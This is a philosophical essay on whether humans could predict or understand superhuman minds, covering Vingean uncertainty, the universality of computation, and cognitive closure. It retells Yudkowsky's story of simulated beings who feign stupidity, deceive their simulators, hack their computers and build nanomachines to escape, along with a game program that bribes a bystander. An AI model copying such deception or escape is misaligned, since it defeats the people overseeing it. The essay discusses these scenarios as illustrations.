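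Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge. The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves; otherwise they could have played as well as it did. They still knew that it would try to win, because they had written the procedure it used to choose moves.

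A person could in principle have worked out Deep Blue's moves on paper, as a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person checking one position a minute would need about 380 years to check one second of its work.

Arbital uses an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue to show that knowledge of the outcome does not come from predicting the moves. Suppose that whenever it is Deep Blue's turn, its opponent estimates the probability of each legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, with those same probabilities. The opponent's predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both programs, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well hope to beat RandomBlue.

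She should also react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought unlikely, she should expect to lose faster, because it has probably found something she missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she should be pleased, because the lottery has probably picked a bad one. She can tell the two cases apart because she knows that Deep Blue chooses moves to improve its chances of winning.

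The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a more general way of making such predictions. People can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from its design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. They can also treat it as a rational agent, working out what it wants and what information it has, and then expecting it to do whatever best serves its aims. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It requires no knowledge of what is inside the agent, so people can use it on strangers, cats and computers.

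Dennett thought a person's best hope of beating a chess computer was to work out the most sensible move and expect the computer to play it. Against a much stronger player, she often can't work out that move, but she can still use the intentional stance to predict the result of the game.

### When the aims or the options are unknown

Both methods depend on knowing what the agent wants. In a variant called losing chess, each player tries to get rid of all their own pieces. A spectator who thought he was watching ordinary chess would see an expert give away her queen, and would confidently predict the wrong result.

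After a few games he would probably catch on. Arbital suggests that if an agent's actions keep leading to the same kind of result, that result may be its goal. But this method works less well if the agent acts only once or wants people to misjudge its aims.

People could learn something from what an agent builds even without knowing its aims. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. Engineers could see that the pipes were made of hard metal to keep their shape and that the cables carried electricity efficiently. They might reasonably conclude that something very intelligent had designed the machine. They would understand many of its parts but could not predict what would happen when someone switched it on.

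Predictions can also fail because people don't know what the agent is able to do. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) compares a chess program on the board with the same program in the wider world. A novice can't imagine everything the program might do with its pieces, but knows it won't knock over the board.

That confidence is justified only if he is right about the program's options. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But Yudkowsky imagines a computer that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The opponent expected a draw because he assumed the computer could only choose a square.

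Outside games, an observer may know an agent's aim and correctly predict that it will succeed, but still have little idea what else will happen. Someone who knows that a company wants to build a railway across a valley, and has the means, can predict that trains will eventually run there, but not which farms will lose their land. The problem could be worse with a superhuman AI, which might have options nobody had thought of, including some that people would not expect to work even if they were told about them.

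A very capable agent can also be in a situation where it cannot succeed. Deep Blue with only a king left would lose to an ordinary club player with a king and a queen. To predict that a stronger player will win, people must know enough about the situation to see that a win is possible.

### Ordinary humans, running very fast

Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by examining far more positions than a person could. Could enough speed, and enough minds working together, make ordinary thinking incomprehensible? In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, humans play the part of the superhuman AI.

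One night, stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second. The changes encode a picture that takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next one does not come for ten years. Meanwhile, physicists and codebreakers study the first picture and decide that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. After three pictures, they have a fairly good theory of how the objects move. Millennia later, people realise that some of the objects are creatures with tentacles, trying to teach them the word "rock". The creatures' universe seems to contain a computer that is simulating ours.

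The humans pretend to be stupid. They study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access and break into their computer systems. Then they trick someone into mixing vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones that let the humans act in the aliens' world at a useful speed. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything, so the humans think roughly sixty billion times as fast as the aliens.

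The aliens could not have foreseen any of this, but a reader can follow every stage of the plan. The aliens treat the humans as agents with beliefs and aims, but misjudge them because the humans have deliberately misled them about both.

Yudkowsky also makes the humans cleverer than the aliens, so the story doesn't isolate the effects of speed and numbers. The humans have an average IQ of 140, and they conclude that an alien Einstein might be about as bright as a human undergraduate. But even if the two species were equally intelligent, the aliens would have only three days to anticipate what the humans had half a billion years to plan, so the humans would presumably still surprise them.

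Afterwards, the aliens could learn what had happened, though neither they nor the humans could read all the records of half a billion years. In the story, a hundred million people are born to carry out the plan, one small generation after another, so no single person would know every detail. But if the humans summarised each thousand years on one page, an alien who read a page every two minutes without stopping would finish in about two years. The main steps would take far less time to read, since Yudkowsky explains them in a few paragraphs.

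A summary like this would leave out a great deal. Some of the humans' science might depend on more earlier results than any alien could learn in a lifetime, so the aliens could not understand it in practice. But if each result were no harder than those a human scientist can learn, speed and numbers alone would not put any of them beyond the aliens' understanding in principle.

### What follows from capability alone

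Vinge's Principle, the claim that people cannot foresee exactly what a more capable agent will do, applies only where the hard part is deciding what to do. A coach may know exactly how an Olympic sprinter will run a race and still be unable to run it that way. Even where the principle applies, people can predict some of a more capable agent's actions. In chess, if someone captures a grandmaster's queen, even a beginner can often see that the grandmaster will recapture.

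A machine can also be unpredictable without being capable. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that is worse than people overall may still surprise them by trying strategies they rarely consider.

Within those limits, Vinge's Principle means that a mind much better than people at making difficult choices must be at least partly unpredictable to them. No similar argument shows that it must be opaque, because a person can understand a mechanism without gaining its abilities. An engineer who knows every circuit in a calculator still can't divide ten-digit numbers in her head. People can also be taught a plan they could not have thought of, since they can often check an answer they could not have found.

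Greater capability may even make an agent easier to interpret. A chess player who wins a hundred games in a row was almost certainly trying to win, while a novice who loses a game might have been trying to win, to lose or just to finish quickly.

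## Does the universality of computation put every mind within human reach?

Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that nearly any computer, given enough time and memory, can do whatever any other computer can do. Egan, Deutsch and Aaronson each take this as a reason to think that humans could in principle understand any mind, however capable. The dispute is over whether this fact about computers shows anything about understanding.

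### One machine that can run any program

The Turing machines in the busy beaver game read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, by following a short table of rules. A machine with a single rule can add 1 to any number in binary, the notation that uses only 0s and 1s. It starts at the right end of the number. If the cell holds a 1, the machine writes a 0, moves one cell to the left and applies the same rule again. If the cell holds a 0, it writes a 1 and halts. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve).

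Adding 1 is all this machine can do, and another job would need a machine with another table. But Turing saw that a table of rules is only a piece of text, which can go on a tape like any other. He designed a machine whose own table never changes, but which imitates any other machine once somebody has written that machine's table on its tape. To imitate one step, it does the following:

1. It finds a note of which rule the other machine is using and which cell that machine is reading.
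2. It looks up the rule in the copied table.
3. It changes the copied cell as the rule directs.
4. It updates the note and starts again.

A machine that can do this is a universal machine. Laptops and phones are universal machines too, apart from their limited memory, so the same phone can play chess and edit photographs without new hardware.

A universal computer can be very simple. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin published a universal machine with four states and six symbols, and so at most twenty-four instructions. A person could learn them in an afternoon and carry them out with a pencil. Turing modelled his machines on a human clerk doing sums on squared paper, so a clerk can do any computation the machines can.

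She does need the paper. A machine with a fixed amount of memory and no tape, which computer scientists call a finite automaton, cannot do some very simple jobs, such as checking that a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones. An automaton that can count only to a hundred will fail on a row of two hundred. With a tape, it could keep a tally of any length. Adding the tape is a leap in ability, and nobody knows how to build anything that would produce another like it.

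### Three versions of the argument

In outline, the argument about minds is short:

1. Every mind, human or artificial, works by carrying out computations.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
3. Therefore no mind is beyond human understanding in principle.

An AI is a program, so anyone discussing AI can grant that its mind works by computation, and the claim about the person with paper comes from Turing's mathematics. But the conclusion is about understanding, which neither premise is about. Egan, Deutsch and Aaronson each connect the premises to the conclusion in a different way.

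In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), Egan compares his 1988 Amiga 500, a home computer that loaded programs from floppy disks, with his 2008 iMac. He says the Amiga could do anything the iMac could, except for responding to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap disks all day. He suspects that "something broadly similar" is true of minds. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster than people and know more facts, but they would use the same basic mental tools. So "given enough patience, and a very large notebook", humans could understand whatever the aliens had to say.

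In Egan's version, the human listens to the aliens and takes notes rather than simulating an alien brain on paper. This makes his version more attractive than the outline above, but also less secure. Egan only suspects that minds share a set of tools for understanding, whereas Turing proved that universal machines can all perform the same calculations.

Deutsch makes the much bolder claim that humans are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he concludes that there is "no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". In his view, machines will only do the human kind of thinking faster and with more working memory, so artificial mathematicians and philosophers will never use a concept that humans are inherently unable to grasp.

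The whole passage appears in the discussion below *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), by the mathematician Olle Häggström. Häggström objects to its last sentence, where Deutsch writes that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". By that reasoning, Häggström says, he could never lose a game of chess to the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, because he is a universal explainer too. This is a good objection to the words "every important sense", since an army of robots could defeat people who fully understood it. But it doesn't refute the claim about concepts, because someone can lose every game to Carlsen and still follow his explanation afterwards.

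Deutsch's claim about explanation also goes well beyond the fact about computation. A laptop is a universal machine, but it cannot explain anything without a program for doing so. Deutsch accepts this in *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, where he says that today's computers could create knowledge if they had the right program. Turing's result guarantees that a program for understanding every explanation, if there is one, would run on any universal machine, but it does not show that human brains already contain that program.

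If human understanding were limited only by speed or memory, people could get around the limit with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. Deutsch argues in his book that a limit no amount of speed or memory could overcome would make part of the world inexplicable, and he thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural. But his opponents can hold that some things, though they obey natural laws, can be explained only to minds designed differently from ours.

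*The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), written by a theorist of computing, mostly explains why he did not expect superhuman machines soon. He guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia, which now looks far too long, and he has since written that his views on AI risk have evolved. But one of his arguments does not depend on dates. He had trouble with the idea that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs. He wrote that one might just as well expect to find computers as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, and that we know there are none, since "there is a ceiling to computational expressive power."

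Aaronson made the idea more exact in 2012, in a comment below his blog post *Enough with Bell’s Theorem. New topic*. He conjectured that for every AI that can exist in the physical world, there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times slower. He called this a strong guess, based essentially on the Church–Turing thesis. According to that thesis, a Turing machine can do any calculation a person could do by following definite steps. Nobody can prove the thesis like a theorem, because "definite steps" is an informal idea, but the many attempts to make the idea precise have all led to the same set of calculations.

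### How slow is slow enough?

Suppose a human could follow an AI's thinking if it were slowed down by a factor of k. If k were one million, following one day of the AI's thought would take a million days, or about 2,700 years. Aaronson joked that the issue was "merely" that k could be something like 10²⁰, which he meant as an illustration rather than an estimate. At that rate, following one second of thought would take about 3.2 trillion years, more than two hundred times the age of the universe.

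| Slowdown factor (k) | To follow one second of thought | To follow one day of thought |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 17 minutes | 2.7 years |
| One million | 12 days | 2,700 years |
| One billion | 32 years | 2.7 million years |
| 10²⁰ | 3.2 trillion years | 270 quadrillion years |

Someone who did nothing else for eighty years could follow a full day of thought only if k were below about 29,000. Even if all eight billion people alive could divide the work perfectly, one second of computation at 10²⁰ operations per second would take them about 400 years, and none of them would have followed the whole of it.

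A superhuman mind at the low end of the table might be fairly easy to live with. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, imagines a program that thinks exactly as Albert Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. Starting from what physicists knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. With enough such programs, modelled on other geniuses, human thinkers would have little left to do but understand the results and apply them. They could presumably manage that, since no single idea would be harder than one of Einstein's.

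The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that speed matters less than quality of thought. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster hardly helps. A good scientist knows where to look. Aaronson answered that he had imagined a program that already had Einstein's sense of where to look, and had then sped it up.

Pinker's point is harder to defend if an AI has a better sense of where to look than any human. Suppose the AI can immediately identify the right one of 2⁶⁰ possibilities, while a person has to try them one by one. At one a second, she could need about 37 billion years. She might not have to search at all if the AI told her the answer and why it was right, but then she would be relying on the AI's explanation rather than on the slowdown.

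It isn't obvious that any single slowdown factor k could be large enough. The more a person writes in her notebook, the longer she takes to find the right page, so she falls further behind as the calculation goes on. But Aaronson considers only AIs that can physically exist, and if an AI's memory is finite, the notebook is too, which limits how long a search can take. Even so, k could be far larger than 10²⁰. For example, ordinary computers can imitate quantum computers, but with the most straightforward method the work doubles for every extra quantum bit. For a machine with 300 quantum bits, k would be about 10⁹⁰.

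The conjecture sets no upper limit on k, which also makes it very hard to refute. If people failed to understand an AI slowed down by a factor of a billion, a defender could always say that they should have slowed it down by a factor of a trillion. In practice, a k of 10²⁰ would help people no more than having no k at all.

### Running a mind without understanding it

A program can take far longer to run by hand than to understand. A person checking one chess position a minute would be 12 billion times slower than Deep Blue, yet its programmers understood how it chose its moves without having to slow it down.

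A person can run a program perfectly without understanding what it does. The most famous example is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, follows its instructions, and passes out characters that the people outside read as sensible answers. He has run a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word of them.

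Searle concluded that no computer understands anything just by running a program. Many philosophers and computer scientists disagree. One common reply is that the whole system, made up of Searle, the rule book and the paper, understands Chinese even though Searle does not, just as an English speaker understands English although none of her brain cells does. That may be a good defence of computers, but it doesn't help to show that humans could understand every mind, because on either view Searle doesn't understand Chinese by following the rule book.

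Suppose the rule book contained the program of a superintelligence. After a few trillion years of copying symbols, the person in the room would have written out one of its plans, but she might have no more idea why it would work than if someone had handed it to her. She would be like Susan, the scientist who has checked every step of a simulation. Aaronson himself notes that simple programs can simulate much more complicated ones, and nobody thinks this means the simple program understands the complicated one.

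The argument may also imply that animals could understand things they can't. Rogozhin's universal machine needs at most twenty-four instructions, such as "if the card is red, swap it for a blue one and move left", and a clever dog could perhaps learn that many. If the dog were immortal and had an endless supply of cards, it could run any program, including one that solves calculus problems, without understanding calculus. A reader commenting on the *Interview with Greg Egan* similarly objected that earthworms have nerve cells as we do, so by the same argument they should in theory be able to understand us.

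Egan can reply that he limits his claim to beings that have "mastered abstract reasoning", which excludes dogs and worms. But then abstract reasoning is what sets humans apart, and the universality of computation adds little, since dogs have that too.

Another reader compared two chess programs of the time, Chessmaster and Rybka. They ran on the same hardware, but Rybka was about 400 points stronger on the Elo rating scale for chess. A player with that advantage can expect to score about 10 points in 11 games. A computer running Chessmaster could run Rybka instead, but it will play weaker chess until somebody installs Rybka. Perhaps human brains could likewise run a better program for understanding things, but until they do, people are limited by the one they have.

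A defender of Egan could rely on teaching instead of running minds by hand. This assumes that the aliens' ideas have explanations a human could learn, which is what Yudkowsky doubts. If such explanations exist, the aliens would give them, and the human would take notes, review what she had missed, and test what she had learned on new questions. If she got the answers right, she would comprehend the aliens' ideas in the ordinary sense.

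### Yudkowsky's larger brain

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky says he believes that some insights are impossible to understand at all "without having a brain of sufficient size and sufficient design". He adds that humans don't have the best possible brains and that he doesn't think there should be any maximum. He notes that Egan seems to believe the reverse. Yudkowsky makes this remark as an aside in an essay about whether people with endless lives would run out of interesting things to do. He calls it a deep topic and puts off arguing for it.

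The essay does contain a good example of an insight. When Yudkowsky was quite young, he tried on and off for months to solve a Rubik's Cube. He then borrowed a library book on cubes, applied its methods, and discovered that his cube was unsolvable because somebody had taken it apart and put it back together in an impossible position.

One can use parity, which means whether a number is odd or even, to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube are impossible to solve. A quarter turn of one face moves four corner pieces round in a ring, which has the same effect as three swaps of two pieces. It does the same to four edge pieces. Each turn therefore amounts to six swaps, so any series of turns amounts to an even number of swaps. If a cube is finished except that two edge pieces have changed places, solving it would take one swap. Since one is odd, no series of turns can solve it.

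A person who didn't know about parity could reach the same conclusion by checking every position that turning can produce and finding that this one was not among them. There are about 43 quintillion, so at one a second she would need 1.4 trillion years. At the end she would know that the cube was unsolvable but not why, and she would have to start again for a cube of a different size. The parity explanation takes about a minute and works for other puzzles too.

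The example supports Egan and Deutsch in one way, because it shows that a good explanation can replace an enormous calculation. A mind that would take trillions of years to run by hand might take far less time to understand. But the example also illustrates Yudkowsky's fear. A creature that could not grasp parity would have to do the whole calculation, however patient it was. Yudkowsky would bet against anyone teaching parity to a chimpanzee, and there might be some other idea that humans cannot grasp.

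He also points out that some insights depend on earlier ones. For example, it is easier to invent group theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with moves like those of the cube, after solving a cube. This does not refute Egan, because a patient student can learn things in the right order. A counterexample would have to be an idea that the student still could not understand after learning everything leading up to it. Yudkowsky cannot produce one, because if he could explain the idea well enough to convince anyone, it would not be out of reach.

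### Where is the threshold?

Egan thinks that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other reasoning being. This raises the question of where the threshold lies, since people differ a great deal in what they manage to understand. Harris pressed Deutsch on this by asking him to imagine that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100 and that none of the survivors' descendants ever exceeded it. Harris suggested that they would not have built the internet and would probably not have come up with the idea of computation. They would then have been cut off from the discovery that is supposed to show that humans can understand everything.

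Deutsch did not accept the example. He regards IQ as a kind of knowledge, so he would expect some people in the next generation to score above 100 again if their culture was right. Harris then asked him simply to imagine seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand what Turing was doing. Deutsch replied that this nightmare had already happened. For almost all of human existence, he said, people had the capacity to do everything we do now, but they made no progress because their culture was wrong.

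He has a point about history. Everyone alive is descended from people who could not read, and a few thousand years is a short time for brains to change much. Anyone who judged those people by what they understood would have badly underestimated them. But culture can't explain all the differences between people. Some adults with severe intellectual disabilities never learn to count, however good the teaching. If a person either is or isn't a universal explainer, there is a line somewhere between them and Turing. If the line is near the bottom of the human range, nearly everyone is a universal explainer, and most people who give up on quantum physics lack only time, interest or background. The claim that humans can understand anything would hold for only a few people if the line is near the top.

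The ability to understand may also increase gradually from person to person, with no dividing line. In that case, there is no particular reason it should stop at the level of the cleverest human, and a mind with more of it might understand things that no human could.

Computation does have a threshold. A machine is either universal or not, and a universal machine can gain only speed and memory. But this threshold is so low that the immortal dog passes it. Deutsch needs a second threshold, for explanation, that ordinary people pass and dogs don't. No theorem like Turing's shows that it exists. Turing could prove things about computation because he had defined a computing machine exactly, and nobody has defined an explanation as exactly.

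Natural selection does not favour understanding for its own sake, and humans may be barely clever enough to have a civilisation. It might therefore seem a suspicious coincidence if our ancestors had already reached the highest possible level of understanding when they began to farm and build cities. Someone who believes in a line between universal explainers and other minds can fairly reply that, if only universal explainers can do science, any species that does science must have crossed the line, even if only just. Our recent and rather shaky start is therefore no evidence against the line, though this reply does not show that the line exists.

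### Notebooks, computers and implants

A notebook increases how much a person can store, but not how much she can think about at once. In another comment on the *Interview with Greg Egan*, a reader argues that this limit matters because conscious understanding requires enough working memory to model a complex set of relationships all at once, which is different from working through a single stream of tasks. Someone who read a novel through a slot that showed one letter at a time would see every word, but might well be unable to follow the plot.

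People can learn to hold more in mind by grouping parts into larger units. Beginners at Morse code hear separate dots and dashes, while experienced telegraph operators hear whole words. A good explanation similarly gives a single name to something that used to take up a lot of room in the mind. Once a person has understood the argument about swapping pieces of a Rubik's Cube, she can think "parity" without going through the steps again. But there could still be an idea with dozens of parts that must all be considered together, none of which can be grouped this way.

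Deutsch told Harris that available memory does not limit human thinking. People have been adding to their memory and speed for thousands of years with writing and with language itself, which lets several of them work on the same problem, and they now use computers as well. If some alien theory took up a terabyte and the human brain could hold only about 100 gigabytes, he said, people could in principle enlarge their brains. He expects the technology for making better AIs to eventually make better implants too.

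Harris worried that superhuman AI might come before brain implants, because it might be easier to build than a way to connect anything to a brain. People might even need the AI to tell them how to make that connection. There would then be a period, possibly a decisive one, in which nobody could keep up with the AI. Deutsch thought this was a bit implausible. Even if Harris were right, that would not refute the claim about what humans can understand in principle, because the claim does not depend on when the implants arrive.

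The implants raise a different difficulty for that claim, because the person who has them may no longer be the human it was about. A woman with a notebook obviously still is, but if surgeons made her brain a thousand times larger and rebuilt it to a new design, she would be human mainly in the sense that she had started out as one. The claim that humans can understand any mind would then mean that humans could turn into something that can. Yudkowsky would have little reason to object, since in *Complex Novelty* he looks forward to people acquiring "larger brains, improved mind designs".

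Allowing surgery also makes the claim less specific to humans. Deutsch told Harris that nanosurgery could probably implant ideas in a chimpanzee's brain that would make it a creative person like us. If a human altered by surgery still counts as a human, a chimpanzee altered by surgery should still count as a chimpanzee, and chimpanzees could then understand every mind too.

One way to separate the cases is to ask what the person can do once the aid is removed. Someone who has learned about parity from a book can still say which cubes are unsolvable after returning the book. If someone with an implant could still answer new questions about the alien theory after it was switched off, an ordinary human brain would evidently be able to hold the theory. If she remembered only that it had all made sense, the brain and implant together would have understood the theory, much as Searle's critics say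 that the whole room understands Chinese. The test is a little harsh, since people also lose track of a long proof when they put the pages down, but they can pick the pages up and follow the proof again with the brains they were born with.

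## Are there ideas or minds that humans could never grasp?

The argument that some ideas are beyond human understanding usually begins with animals. A rat can quickly learn its way round a house, but nobody could teach it what an electron is. Its brain evolved to find food and avoid cats. Human brains evolved too, so they probably also have limits, and some truths may be as far beyond people as electrons are beyond rats. Writing things down would not help people past a limit of this kind, just as it would not help a rat understand electrons.

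Understanding another mind is different from being able to grasp all its ideas. A shepherd may be unable to follow a physicist's work and still see at once that the physicist is cold and wants to come indoors.

### An explanation that nobody could reach

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp electrons, which monkeys presumably cannot. Closure does not make a thing unreal or supernatural, since electrons existed long before anyone could think about them.

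McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds worked. The creature might be fairly bright, and could wonder why water boils and iron rusts. But it could never form the idea of an atom, because it has never perceived one, so ordinary chemistry would always puzzle it.

McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain why we have experiences, just as some natural process must have produced living things from lifeless matter. People could look for that property through introspection or by studying the brain. Through introspection, they are aware of a pain but not of how it depends on the brain. When they study the brain, they perceive it as an object in space, with parts of various shapes and sizes, and McGinn cannot see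 how any arrangement of parts in space would explain an experience.

Scientists also infer things that they cannot perceive. McGinn argues that they form these ideas by extending what they perceive, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. Even if they can form concepts in ways that depend less on perception, he says, explaining physical observations only requires more physical properties. He concludes that studying the brain will not lead to the property that explains consciousness either.

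This last step is the weakest. Physicists work with concepts such as the curvature of spacetime, which is not a smaller version of anything people can see. Researchers also don't have to rely on physical observations alone, since they can ask people what they are experiencing while scanning their brains. McGinn could reply that matching reports to scans explains nothing. But his confidence that no explanation will ever come rests largely on his inability to imagine one, and he admits that the long history of failure is suggestive rather than conclusive.

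If he is right, greater intelligence might not help. McGinn says that our descendants will still be unable to solve the problem, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection. An AI that learned about the world through cameras and about itself by monitoring its own states might be equally unable to solve it, even if it outperformed people at everything else. McGinn suggests that a mind able to solve the problem might have to think about brains the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's later book in the London Review of Books, the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor wrote that perhaps we are "smart in the wrong way".

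### Problems, mysteries and built-in limits

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects the growth of the mind to be limited in the same way. He says that rats cannot learn a maze based on prime numbers, such as one where the correct turns are at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh junctions. A differently built intelligence might easily solve what are mysteries to us.

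Chomsky also mentions ants and bees, which can navigate in ways that people cannot match without instruments. But this is an example of capability, since biologists understand how a bee finds its way home better than the bee does, which has no explanation of it.

Chomsky has a sharper reply to Deutsch, who holds that humans can understand any explanation. Even if people could keep finding better explanations forever, he says, it would not follow that they could find every one. There are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is Greek, just as there are infinitely many whole numbers and pi is not among them.

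That logic is correct, but the examples are less discouraging than they look. English speakers can translate Greek, and mathematicians can define pi using only whole numbers and arithmetic, as four times the sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 and so on. In both cases, people can use what they already have to reach what is missing. Chomsky has not shown whether this is always possible.

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, gave the name "epistemic boundedness" to the idea that something built into humans limits the problems they can solve, and so what they can know. He described two very different things that might be built in. One is information, such as the facts about possible languages that Chomsky believes every child is born with. The other is machinery. For example, the psychologist George Miller found that people can repeat a list of only about seven unrelated items after hearing it once.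 Fodor's crude picture of this is a box in the head that some things fall out of when more than seven are put in.

Taking notes makes up for limited memory, but it does much less for a mind that cannot form the right concept, because such a mind would not know what to write down. Some philosophers reply that people can borrow concepts from experts. A patient who complains of arthritis is talking about the disease his doctor knows about, even if he could not say what it is. People could borrow words from an AI in the same way to talk about its discoveries, but that would not mean they understood them.

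### Is human mathematics too narrow?

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, suspects that human understanding has more fundamental limits than an inability to solve a few hard problems. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) starts from the fact that brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the African savanna. If a complete science requires a mental ability that neither helped them survive there nor arose as a by-product of one that did, people probably lack it.

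Nobody knows whether some ideas require a mental ability that humans lack. People can do quantum physics, which was no use on the savanna, so evidently a good deal of what they can understand goes beyond what helped their ancestors survive. Wolpert suggests that writing, tools and culture have greatly enlarged the abilities humans began with, perhaps without adding any new kinds.

He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has been true in all *n* cases so far, the probability that it will be true in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Other species number in the billions, and none can understand the whole of reality. If *n* is one billion, the chance that humans are an exception is about one in a billion. But the same calculation would imply that humans almost certainly cannot do algebra, since no other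 species can do that either.

Wolpert's best argument concerns the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite list, and every proof is a finite series of such statements. Human speech has the same form, and people developed it for purposes such as boasting about a hunt. Wolpert thinks it would be remarkable luck if that form also suited the deepest facts about the universe. Ants that could describe the world only in scent trails might believe they had the same luck. Mathematicians have studied systems with infinitely long sentences, but they describe those systems with finite strings of symbols. Wolpert wonders whether there could be mathematics that no finite description could capture.

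Physicists have used finite strings of symbols to predict eclipses and steer spacecraft, and their predictions succeeded when they could have failed. Wolpert can reply that people test their theories only on the small part of reality they can conceive of, and it is hard to see what evidence could prove him right or wrong. But if finite strings cannot capture part of reality, an AI running on ordinary computers has the same limitation as the people who built it, because its program and every answer it prints are also finite strings.

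### Monkeys are not baffled

Dennett objected that the animals in these comparisons are not puzzled by what they cannot understand. A monkey does not wonder about electrons, because it cannot understand the question, let alone the answer. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness and argue about which answers would be good. They are therefore not in the monkey's position, and McGinn needs another reason to think they cannot understand the answer.

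Someone who can ask a question may not be able to understand the answer. McGinn's imaginary creature can ask why water boils but can't understand the explanation, and he adds that children are often in this position for a while. A bright ten-year-old can understand Fermat's last theorem, which says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube, and that the same is true of all higher powers. Mathematicians did eventually prove it, but that took more than 350 years, and most adults would need years of study to follow the proof.

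Dennett's objection also leaves out the questions that people cannot ask. Wolpert gives the example of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, which lacks even the notion of a question. Humans might likewise have no notion of something just as basic to understanding the world.

If humans could not even conceive of an idea, they would not notice that it was missing. The things humans could never grasp are therefore more likely to be things nobody has ever mentioned than the puzzles that have troubled philosophers for centuries. Wolpert suggests that people might one day ask a more intelligent AI, or an alien, whether such things exist. A bare "yes" would be hard to check, but it would be more believable if the AI kept achieving things that people could not explain and had not imagined.

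### Theories that work but make no sense

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), the philosophers Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure, either of which can happen without the other. One, which they call psychological closure, is being unable to grasp a theory intuitively, so that it never feels as if it makes sense. The other, which they call representational closure, is being unable to produce the true theory at all.

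| | The theory makes intuitive sense | The theory does not |
|---|---|---|
| People can have the true theory | The heart pumps blood round the body | A particle can be in two places at once |
| People cannot have the true theory | A false theory of consciousness that seems right | Consciousness, if McGinn is right |

McGinn needs to show that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach. Vlerick and Boudry say that he mostly describes how bewildering the subject feels, and bewilderment is a poor guide to what we can grasp. Ptolemy's theory that the sun goes round the earth makes intuitive sense but is false. Quantum theory makes little intuitive sense, but physicists can write down its equations and predict what particles will do. Mathematicians likewise calculate with infinity, although nobody can picture an infinite space.

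The criticism is a little unfair to McGinn, whose 1989 paper argues about how people acquire concepts as well as how they feel. But much of that argument depends on asking readers to imagine a property of the brain that would remove the mystery. Failing to do so shows a limit of the reader's imagination, not necessarily of human understanding. Few people in 1800 could have imagined the equations of quantum theory, which physicists later worked out.

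Chomsky draws a gloomier lesson from the history of physics. Isaac Newton's theory implied that the sun pulls on the earth across empty space, with nothing to transmit the pull, and Newton himself considered this absurd. Later physicists got used to the idea, but Chomsky thinks they had lowered their aims from making the world intelligible to making intelligible theories about it. Vlerick and Boudry think similar history shows science breaking through the limits of common sense.

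But people could comprehend the motions of the planets with Newton's theory, because they could use it to answer new questions. Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. Einstein's later theory partly justified Newton's discomfort, because in it gravity no longer acts instantly across a distance.

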